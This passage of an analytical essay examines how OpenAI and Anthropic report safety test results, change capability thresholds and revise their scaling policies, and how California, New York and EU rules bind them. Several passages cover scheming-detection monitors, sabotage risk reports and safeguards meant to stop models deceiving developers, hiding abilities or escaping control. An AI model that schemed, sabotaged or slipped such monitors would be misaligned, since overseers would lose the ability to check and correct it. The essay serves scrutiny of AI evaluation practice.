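Experts disagreed about the decision. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher who asked not to be named thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. The subject has since returned as "harmful manipulation", one of the four risk areas in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company published that document in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements.

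### Replacing tests openly

OpenAI has been more open about changes to individual tests. It used to test for disallowed answers, such as encouraging self-harm, with a set of "Standard" evaluations. Models eventually did so well that the scores hardly distinguished one from another. OpenAI therefore introduced a harder set, Production Benchmarks, and gave this reason in its system cards. It modelled the new questions on difficult conversations from its live products, choosing cases that its existing models handled badly.

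The new test can still detect differences between models. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card of March 2026, OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-5.2 Thinking overall, with significant improvements on self-harm and non-violent crime. But readers can no longer compare the new scores with those in older cards, because a model could get 99% on the old test and 85% on the new one without being any less safe.

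OpenAI partly solves this by running older models on the new questions. But it uses the latest versions of those models, so their scores may differ slightly from the ones it published at launch.

The way OpenAI chose the questions also creates a bias. Suppose an old and a new model each mishandle 200 of the same 10,000 conversations, but only 100 of their failures overlap. On a test built from the old model's 200 failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 50%, even though both fail equally often overall. Comparisons with the models whose failures went into the test therefore tend to exaggerate progress, though comparisons between two later models don't have this problem.

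Another weakness is that scores on hard questions don't show how often things go wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI added a pilot test to the GPT-5.4 card that helps with this. It took a broadly representative sample of past conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.4 write the final reply in each. From this it estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy before counting other safeguards, or about one violation in every 2,100 replies. People may use a new model differently, but this figure is much easier to interpret than a score on hand-picked hard cases.

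OpenAI also replaced its jailbreak test with a harder one, in which the attacker adapts over several messages, and ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the new test for comparison. It did much the same with a test of whether a model asks for confirmation before taking risky actions on a user's computer.

OpenAI's decision to drop two more tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory, is less straightforward. Both belong to a set that measures whether a second AI model can spot misbehaviour by reading the first model's written reasoning. GPT-5.4 did substantially worse on them than GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's staff read samples and concluded that much of the decline probably came from faulty grading. In Anti-Scheming, for example, the monitoring model flagged behaviour that looked suspicious but that the grader did not count as the specific failure being tested. OpenAI published the poor results, explained the problem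 and said it would leave both tests out of future cards until it had fixed them.

By the standards of COMPare, this was a properly declared change, but it can still bias the results. OpenAI looked for errors in the tests where its model had got worse, and described no similar check of the tests where it had improved. All tests contain some errors, and a company that looks for them only after bad results will discard more bad results than good ones. OpenAI could avoid this by checking a random sample from every test. In a note, OpenAI also says that it updated this section of the card on 24 April, seven weeks after publication, but doesn't explain what changed, whereas a trial registry would show both versions.

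### Comparing ratings and test lists across cards

The ratings in three system cards from 2025 and 2026 show how version 2 of the framework affected comparisons over time. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first under that version.

| Card | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Autonomy or self-improvement | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
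| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High | No longer tracked |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Treated as High | Treated as High | Below High | No longer tracked |

OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels in version 2 of the framework, so readers can't tell from the ratings whether o3 was closer to High than o3-mini had been. It also split "model autonomy" into several parts and kept only the self-improvement part as a tracked category.

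The definition of "High" also changed. Under the *Beta*, a model that helped an expert develop any new biological threat counted as High. Version 2 defines High only by the help a model gives novices with known threats. It mentions new threats only under Critical, and they must be "highly dangerous". A model that helps experts develop a moderately dangerous new threat might therefore have been rated High in 2023 but neither High nor Critical in 2025.

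The lists of individual tests can reveal gaps that the ratings don't. In the chemical and biological section of the o3-mini card, OpenAI lists ten tests and gives results for nine. The missing result is for an expert probe of whether the model could help design new weapons, and the section doesn't explain its absence. OpenAI also names four other sets of questions that it ran but that are "not included here". In total, it reported results for nine of the 14 tests it named, or 64%.

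OpenAI disclosed that the four extra sets exist but left out their results. It describes these sets as "contextual", meaning that they provide background. However, it published results for other contextual tests in the same card, so that label alone doesn't justify the omission.

OpenAI explained smaller changes in the o3-mini card more carefully. It had removed one web-browsing task since the o1 card because of technical problems and updated less than 10% of its hacking challenges to fix bugs. It also labelled results that came from an earlier version of the model. These labels matter because the released model may differ from the one tested. A former employee told the Financial Times that releasing a different model was "bad practice", and OpenAI replied that the versions were "basically identical".

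In the parts of the GPT-5.4 card that cover everyday safety and written reasoning, OpenAI replaced two tests, added the pilot and announced that it would drop two others, and it explained each change. A test that it dropped silently wouldn't appear in the card, so readers can find one only by comparing each card with earlier ones. OpenAI could make this unnecessary by listing every test from the previous card and what happened to it.

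### Results from a model that never came out

OpenAI may never publish a system card for a model it withholds. In September 2026, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It had planned to release the model in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards.

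The public learns from this that the model failed and roughly why. A system card would normally also include the tests, the scores and a comparison with earlier models. OpenAI hasn't promised to publish one in this situation, because its version 2 commitment covers only "major deployments".

A company should withhold a model that fails, and OpenAI did not hide the failure. But the details would help people judge later models. If OpenAI changes the training and the next version passes, readers will want to know whether it passed the same tests with the same pass mark, and how many versions failed before it.

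David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned soon afterwards, in October 2026. He explained why in an essay for The Atlantic titled *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. NDTV Profit reported that he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and had overseen the reports for 12 major launches.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to Mint. He objected that the company releases systems, finds problems and then strengthens the safeguards, which allows failures that could become more serious as models improve. He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields and to develop better ways of ensuring that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

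In the passages that Mint and NDTV Profit reported, Robinson did not allege that the system cards were false or that OpenAI had left out results. His resignation is therefore evidence, from someone well placed to know, about how carefully the company works, but only indirect evidence about its reports. A company in a hurry may have less time to fine-tune a model for testing or check its graders, but it can still report accurately on the tests it runs.

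OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Its treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the second claim. OpenAI also said it was improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators, who could in principle do some of the checking that the *Beta* had assigned to independent auditors.

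## Anthropic: from fixed thresholds to argued risk reports

OpenAI doesn't publish the test scores it treats as warning signs, but Anthropic published many of its own in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. It printed them next to the results, so readers could see how close the model had come to each one. Nine months later, a newer model had passed most of the tests meant to rule out one important ability, and Anthropic rewrote the policy that the tests were part of.

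### If-then rules and a promise to pause

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 on if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic (2026) recalls that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely unspecified, hoping to add the details once it knew more about the models that would require them.

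Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

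Anthropic loosened its plans for testing well before it loosened its promise to pause. In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, it stopped relying on "prespecified evaluations" and instead required staff to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In version 2.1, from March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists both changes and the reasons for them.

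In October 2024, Anthropic also published a list of times it had fallen short of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy. Anthropic thought the new tasks were better and the old rule ambiguous. The change was outcome switching until Anthropic disclosed it. Few of the medical journals in the COMPare study were as open about their own papers. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk, but outsiders had no way to check that.

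### A threshold beside each test

In the Claude Opus 4 card, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, meant to show that a model is below a capability threshold, from rule-in tests, meant to show that it has crossed one. Rule-in tests are harder to run, and most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. For each test, the card usually gives the method, the threshold and then the result.

| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
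|---|---|---|
| Trial of bioweapons planning | A gain of 2.8 times or less keeps risk acceptable | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out the need for ASL-3; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it |
| Fixing 42 hard software bugs | More than 50% solved | 40% |
| Removing near-duplicates from a data file | 20% of attempts succeed | 33% |
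| Second suite of AI research tasks | 0.6 | 0.355 |
| Staff survey | Under half think the model could replace a junior researcher, and the median productivity gain is below 3 times | 0 of 4 think so |

The table covers only part of the card, and the card itself is incomplete. Anthropic withheld some weapons-related thresholds and results because it considered them too sensitive, though it shared its full assessment with outside testing partners. It ran no chemical weapons tests of its own, and it doesn't publish the results of the nuclear-risk tests it runs with the US government.

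### The trial of bioweapons planning

The first test in the table is a controlled trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. These trials were rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

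Anthropic's analysis of the threat suggested that a model would add significant risk if it made people at least five times as successful, and that a gain of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. A written plan is much weaker evidence than a real attempt, because it doesn't test laboratory skill, access to materials or persistence. To be cautious, Anthropic still used "a similar uplift threshold" for the trial.

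The control group scored 25% on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, which is 2.53 times as high. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, was 1.70. Every participant made errors serious enough to make the plan fail.

Opus 4 therefore did not cross the threshold. But Anthropic decided that the result was too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

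The statistics support that caution, because a trial of this size can't distinguish a 2.53-fold gain from a 2.8-fold one. Anthropic gives both group averages with a margin of plus or minus 13 points but doesn't say what the margin means. If it is the spread of individual scores, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7-fold to 3.7-fold. If it is the uncertainty in the averages, the range is wider.

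The trial also couldn't have reached the upper threshold, because the control score was 25% and a five-fold gain would have required a score of 125%. The trial could help show that a model was safe enough, but no result could have proved it dangerous by that standard.

Other evidence supported Anthropic's decision. Opus 4 scored above the 80% rule-in threshold on one of the two virology tasks, and Deloitte's biosecurity specialists reported substantially more risk in some parts of the process. Because this evidence was worse, Anthropic overrode a favourable result on its main trial instead of relying on the most convenient score.

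In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published a few weeks after the release, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether such tests measure the real danger. Anthropic admits in the card that it doesn't know how a gain in a trial translates into the real world. It has since supported a larger study in a working laboratory, but described the results as still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

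The card doesn't say when Anthropic chose 2.8. It describes only one threshold as "pre-committed", the 0.6 on the second suite of AI research tasks, and readers can't verify that. Publishing the card did, however, show that its thresholds existed by that date, so readers could use them as a plan for the next model, whether or not Anthropic meant them that way.

### When models pass the rule-out tests

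A rule-out test stops being useful once models pass it. Opus 4 succeeded in one in three attempts at the data-file task, above the limit of one in five, so Anthropic declared the test "saturated and no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation". It also considered the virology questions saturated because an older model had already beaten the experts' average.

The model may still have been safe, since a model that can clean up a data file may be unable to do a researcher's job. But each saturated test leaves the company with one fewer way to show that a model is safe, and the company must then choose a replacement.

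The best example is the AI R&D-4 threshold (level 4 in AI research and development). A model crosses it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to write a detailed case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

In May 2025, Opus 4 scored well below most of the relevant thresholds. On the second research suite, it scored 0.355, lower than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.440. Anthropic suggested that Opus 4 might have scored lower because the company had tuned the prompts for Sonnet 3.7. If so, the score understated what Opus 4 could do, but it would still have had to rise by about 70% to reach the threshold of 0.6.

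Six months later, the margin had nearly disappeared. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduced the conclusion of the Claude Opus 4.5 card on 24 November, the day of its release. Anthropic had determined that the model did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult", partly because the model was approaching or surpassing high scores on the rule-out tests.

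By February 2026, those tests could no longer settle the question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had "roughly reached the pre-defined thresholds" for straightforwardly ruling out AI R&D-4, and had exceeded most of the thresholds on short tasks. Anthropic still concluded that the model hadn't crossed AI R&D-4. It relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex work, and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

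Some of the 16 did think it could already do so with good enough supporting software. This view had some support, since an experimental set-up more than doubled the model's performance on one of the tests, speeding up low-level code. The conclusion therefore depended on elicitation as well as the model.

### Had Anthropic named the new evidence in advance?

Anthropic had already described the survey in the Opus 4 card nine months earlier, along with a rule for interpreting the results (shown in the table above). It said it would also consider how staff described the model's strengths and weaknesses. Opus 4.6 was well within the rule's limit on replacing a junior researcher, since 0 of 16 respondents said it could and the limit was half. Anthropic had warned that both the survey and its thresholds were likely to change.

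Anthropic hadn't announced that the survey would become the main evidence. In May 2025, the survey supported test scores that mostly led to the same conclusion. By February 2026, the scores were no longer reassuring, and most of the argument depended on the survey. Anthropic had planned "closer scrutiny" if a model scored above 0.6 on the research suite, but it hadn't said what it would need to find.

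The employees are well placed to judge whether a model can do their jobs, and their judgment is probably more informative than any benchmark. But they work for the company that wants to release the model, and they may share the same blind spots. Outsiders also can't rerun a survey of Anthropic's staff, as they could, in principle, rerun a coding test.

Anthropic does well on completeness here. All the autonomy tests in the Opus 4 card also appear in the contents lists of the cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, except the data-file task, which Anthropic had already declared saturated. The Opus 4.6 card adds one set of measures, on how much AI speeds up work inside the company. Anthropic also tested several versions of Opus 4.6 from different points in training and used the highest score from any of them in its assessment, which is a cautious way to select results.

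Anthropic also partly avoided the problem by promising, when it released Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for later, more capable models as if they had crossed AI R&D-4. Such a report assesses whether a model could secretly undermine the company's work, and what would stop it. Anthropic published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, explaining that it didn't want to rely only on assessments "more subjective than we would like". The same day, it changed the description of the promise in the Opus 4.6 card from "all future models" to "all future frontier models". It logged the edit in the revised *System Card* (2026) and said the new wording matched the original promise.

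This is a sensible response to an unclear result. If the required safeguard is easy enough to put in place, a company can adopt it without first settling whether the model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic had also done with ASL-3. This approach works less well when the required response is to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and wasn't on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

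### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One industry recommendation is that, at the highest level of ability, developers should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state couldn't steal the model. But Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

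Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause but kept two narrower promises to delay, both for "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race in which some companies are careless, which is the situation most people worry about.

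Version 3.0 also dropped AI R&D-4. None of its four thresholds concerns replacing an entry-level researcher. The two closest thresholds cover AI systems in a position to sabotage important work and, at a much higher level, the automation of research done by large teams. Anthropic said it couldn't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold.

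Version 3.0 introduced two documents. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals rather than hard commitments and promises to grade itself on them openly. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

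The second is the risk report, which Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months. It covers all the models Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally. In each report, Anthropic has to:

- describe the ways its models could cause a catastrophe
- give the test results and other evidence it considered
- explain its safeguards and the risk that remains
- argue whether the benefits justify that risk
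- report notable changes from the practices described in the last report, and any roadmap goals it missed

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, only if the argument depends heavily on competitors being just as risky.

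Anthropic also committed to outside review, but only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic judges whether each condition applies. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their conclusions. Anthropic said no current model required such a review but it was already running pilots. METR has since reviewed part of a later report.

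Readers can therefore still check some things against a plan. They can see whether a report came out on time and whether it has all the promised parts. About once a year, an outside firm is also supposed to check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. But the policy no longer specifies a result that would oblige Anthropic to stop, and it doesn't name the tests that would produce one. (Anthropic deals with its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.)

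### Four revisions in under five months

Anthropic has revised version 3.0 four times. In the timeline below, the dates for models come from their system cards.

| Date | Document | Threshold change or result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 card | AI R&D-4 not crossed, but hard to rule out |
| Early February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 card | AI R&D-4 not crossed, mainly on staff judgement |
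| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 | New AI research threshold: a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 2 April 2026 | Version 3.1 | The threshold concerns progress in AI abilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 29 April 2026 | Version 3.2 | No threshold change; the Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 26 May 2026 | Version 3.3 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
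| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 card | No advance beyond Anthropic's most capable model |
| 30 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 card | AI research threshold not crossed |
| 8 July 2026 | Version 3.4 | AI progress must speed up overall, not merely be faster than it would be without AI |

An example from Anthropic helps explain the changes to the AI research threshold. In the example, more computing power and better methods together make AI training 9 times as effective in a normal year. Two such years would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if training becomes about 81 times as effective in a single year. Doubling each researcher's output might speed up progress by much less, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power.

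Version 3.4 addresses the case where AI doubles the rate of progress but the year still looks normal. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 this year without AI's help, and that AI's help brings it back up to 9, which is two successive factors of 3. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress may simply continue. The reason is coherent, but it means that AI could be doing a very large share of the research before Anthropic reports a crossing on this measure. In that situation, a model can still cross under the current version if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

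Version 3.3 raised the expertise a model needs to reach the weapons threshold but lowered how destructive the weapon must be. Under version 3.0, a model reached the threshold by significantly helping, for example, an expert-backed team to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Now the model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. In its log, Anthropic says only that the new wording will "better track the threat model of concern", so readers have to compare the two versions to find these changes.

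Opus 4.8 came out two days after version 3.3, and Sonnet 5 came out eight days before version 3.4. These dates don't show that Anthropic adjusted a threshold to suit a model, and the new wording probably made no difference to either model's result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 bases its overall conclusion on a comparison with a stronger model. Anthropic (2026) did much the same for Sonnet 5, which scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research.

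The order still matters in judging whether Anthropic fixed its thresholds in advance. It had almost certainly finished most of its tests of Opus 4.8 before version 3.3 took effect, so the public couldn't have known the new weapons threshold before Anthropic knew the results. Readers also need to know which version of a threshold Anthropic used when it says a model "does not cross" it. In the card for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic applied the replacement test from version 3.4 and concluded that the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. For Opus 4.6, the test was whether the model could replace a single entry-level researcher.

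Anthropic documents these changes better than OpenAI or xAI does. It logs each version, usually with reasons, and its updates page has marked-up copies of versions 3.1 to 3.3 that show every edit. But the log is not always precise. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would critique each risk report, but it now promises only internal feedback. The log describes a change in version 3.1 to "how we use internal feedback" without mentioning that the reviewers no longer have to be separate. The log also doesn't list the changes in version 3.0, by far the largest revision, and instead refers readers to a blog post.

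### The argument that fixed thresholds backfired

Anthropic argues that it tested fixed thresholds fairly and found them much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, it describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, so the results don't persuade governments or competitors to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear public signal, but it turned out to be a long period of uncertainty.

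Anthropic also thought that the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cites a report from RAND, a research institute, which found that the strongest standard of security against state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

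Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the original idea in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, argues that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down on its own. That would have greatly harmed the company and, he thinks, done little for the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he thought the pressure was distorting its assessments and would get worse.

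This admission is important because Karnofsky is involved in the process. He expects people to write more honestly about risk when an honest answer doesn't automatically halt the company.

He also argues that a rigid promise about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to the wrong thing. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, because that goal was ambitious but achievable. On security, he worries that the policy drew effort towards preventing model theft and away from duller but more useful improvements. He denies that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, noting that he began pushing for this revision a year before it came out.

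### The argument that nobody can check a judgement

The critics' first complaint is that Anthropic broke its promises. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter told Karnofsky that in almost every conversation, Anthropic employees other than him had presented the policy as an explicit commitment to which people should hold the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving that impression, but points out that the policy always allowed for revision, including if competitors made no similar commitments.

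Others had never believed the promise. Before version 3.0, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that the original policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, a forum post, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, as saying he had called the policy empty. A commenter reasonably asked where he had said so beforehand.

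If these sceptics are right, the old promise was weaker than it looked, so the public lost less from the rewrite. But that isn't much of a defence of Anthropic, which had let people believe the promise was stronger.

The second complaint applies even if nobody felt misled. When a model scores 0.355 against a threshold of 0.6, a reader can disagree with the company about whether the test is any good and still agree about whether the model passed. When the company concludes that the overall risk is low, a reader can find the argument persuasive or not, but can't say that it departs from the plan. Anthropic concedes part of this in version 3.0, acknowledging that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. A company under commercial pressure can also write a persuasive argument for almost any release, and the people who approve Anthropic's reports run the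 company.

Karnofsky replies that outsiders can compare the reports, and that companies will compete to produce better ones. That may happen, but readers can judge a report only on the evidence the company chooses to include.

Both sides tend to treat the fixed thresholds and the promise to pause as a package, though Anthropic could have kept one without the other. Karnofsky's point about pressure is an objection to automatic consequences, and it gives Anthropic no reason to avoid naming in advance its tests and the scores that would change its mind. Researchers running drug trials similarly register an outcome without promising what a regulator will do about the result. Ambiguity is a real problem for fixed tests, but Anthropic could handle it by declaring each change and its reason before testing the next model. It came close to this in the Opus 4 card, where it published a provisional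 rule for its staff survey and warned that the rule would probably change.

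## Laws that hold companies to their own plans

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because its Responsible Scaling Policy was voluntary. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union has a code of practice with comparable duties. All three let companies decide most of what their frameworks say, so their effect depends on how specific each framework is and who interprets it.

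### What the three sets of rules require

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

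Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closely in line with California's law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

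| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Must the company define outcomes before testing? | No. It describes how it sets thresholds | No, much as in California | Partly. It must define measurable levels of risk, but chooses them itself |
| Must it report every test? | No. It summarises its risk assessments and their results | No, much as in California | It must give detailed results for the relevant tests |
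| Who receives the report? | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office, with public summaries where needed |
| Who may change the plan? | The company, with published reasons | The company, with published reasons | The company, with a change log for the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

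None of these rules requires companies to preregister their tests. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for catastrophic risk, but the company doesn't have to name a test, metric or score, or fix any of them before testing begins. OpenAI's unpublished indicative thresholds are therefore compatible with the law, and so was xAI's 50% limit.

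The duty to report is similarly loose. A large developer must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and of their results, by the time it releases a new model. A company that ran ten tests and left two out of its summary might still comply, because the law doesn't require a result for each test. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years, so the state, though not the public, could later compare the two versions.

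Companies that sign the EU code have to disclose more, but mostly in private. Their report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, must explain how they ran and scored each relevant test and how they elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, chosen at random so that the company can't pick only the answers that support its conclusion. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

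All three laws let companies change their plans. In California, a company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The wording seems to allow a company to change its framework on 1 March, release a model on 3 March and publish the change on 31 March. A trial registry would at least show readers the date of each change.

The EU's fines can be much larger than California's. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, while California's limit is $1 million. Gallagher points out that $1 million means little to OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion in early 2026. California's limit applies to each violation, so a long breach could cost more, but only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

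### What the law does about late and missing reports

SB 53 sets a deadline, which the companies' earlier promises lacked. Companies must publish a report before or at the same time as the model, so a system card published three weeks after launch, like the one for OpenAI's deep research, would now be late if the product counted as a new frontier model.

Under one exception in the law, a company doesn't "deploy" a model if it shares the model with outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it. Google could try to claim this exception for a launch like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called "experimental", though the claim would be hard to maintain for a model offered to hundreds of millions of people.

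Under the other exception, a company needs a new report on an updated model only if the model is "substantially modified", and the company explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. Google released the updated Deep Think six weeks after SB 53 took effect. Whether Google had to publish a report on that update therefore depends largely on its own criteria.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The law protects staff who manage these risks if they report violations to the attorney general. These staff may be the only people who know that the company ran a test and didn't report it.

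### GPT-5.3-Codex: the first public test

In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had questioned Google about Deep Think, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework and therefore the law.

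The charge was about safeguards, not missing test results. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework calls for special protections when a model is rated High for cybersecurity. These protections are meant to stop the model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

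OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded the wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were needed only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It had added the clarification in the model's system card.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense. If the safeguards are meant to contain a model that acts on its own, autonomy is relevant. A model that is skilled at hacking but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to escape its developers' control than one that can stay on task for days.

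But OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and that it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous tasks. That makes OpenAI's confidence harder to accept without a published score that would have counted as enough autonomy to need the safeguards. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had that much autonomy, because a model can lead a benchmark without crossing the threshold.

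The dispute is a good example of how a company can interpret its plan after it has the result. The two readings can be set side by side:

| Test result | Safeguards required on the Midas Project's reading? | On OpenAI's reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Below High for cybersecurity | No | No |
| High, without long-range autonomy | Yes | No |
| High, with long-range autonomy | Yes | Yes |

The readings differ only on the middle row. No earlier model had been rated High for cybersecurity, so OpenAI may not have noticed the ambiguity before. But by the time it published the clarification, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex belonged in that row, and it chose the reading that required nothing more of it. Few people could have complained if it had published the same clarification in December.

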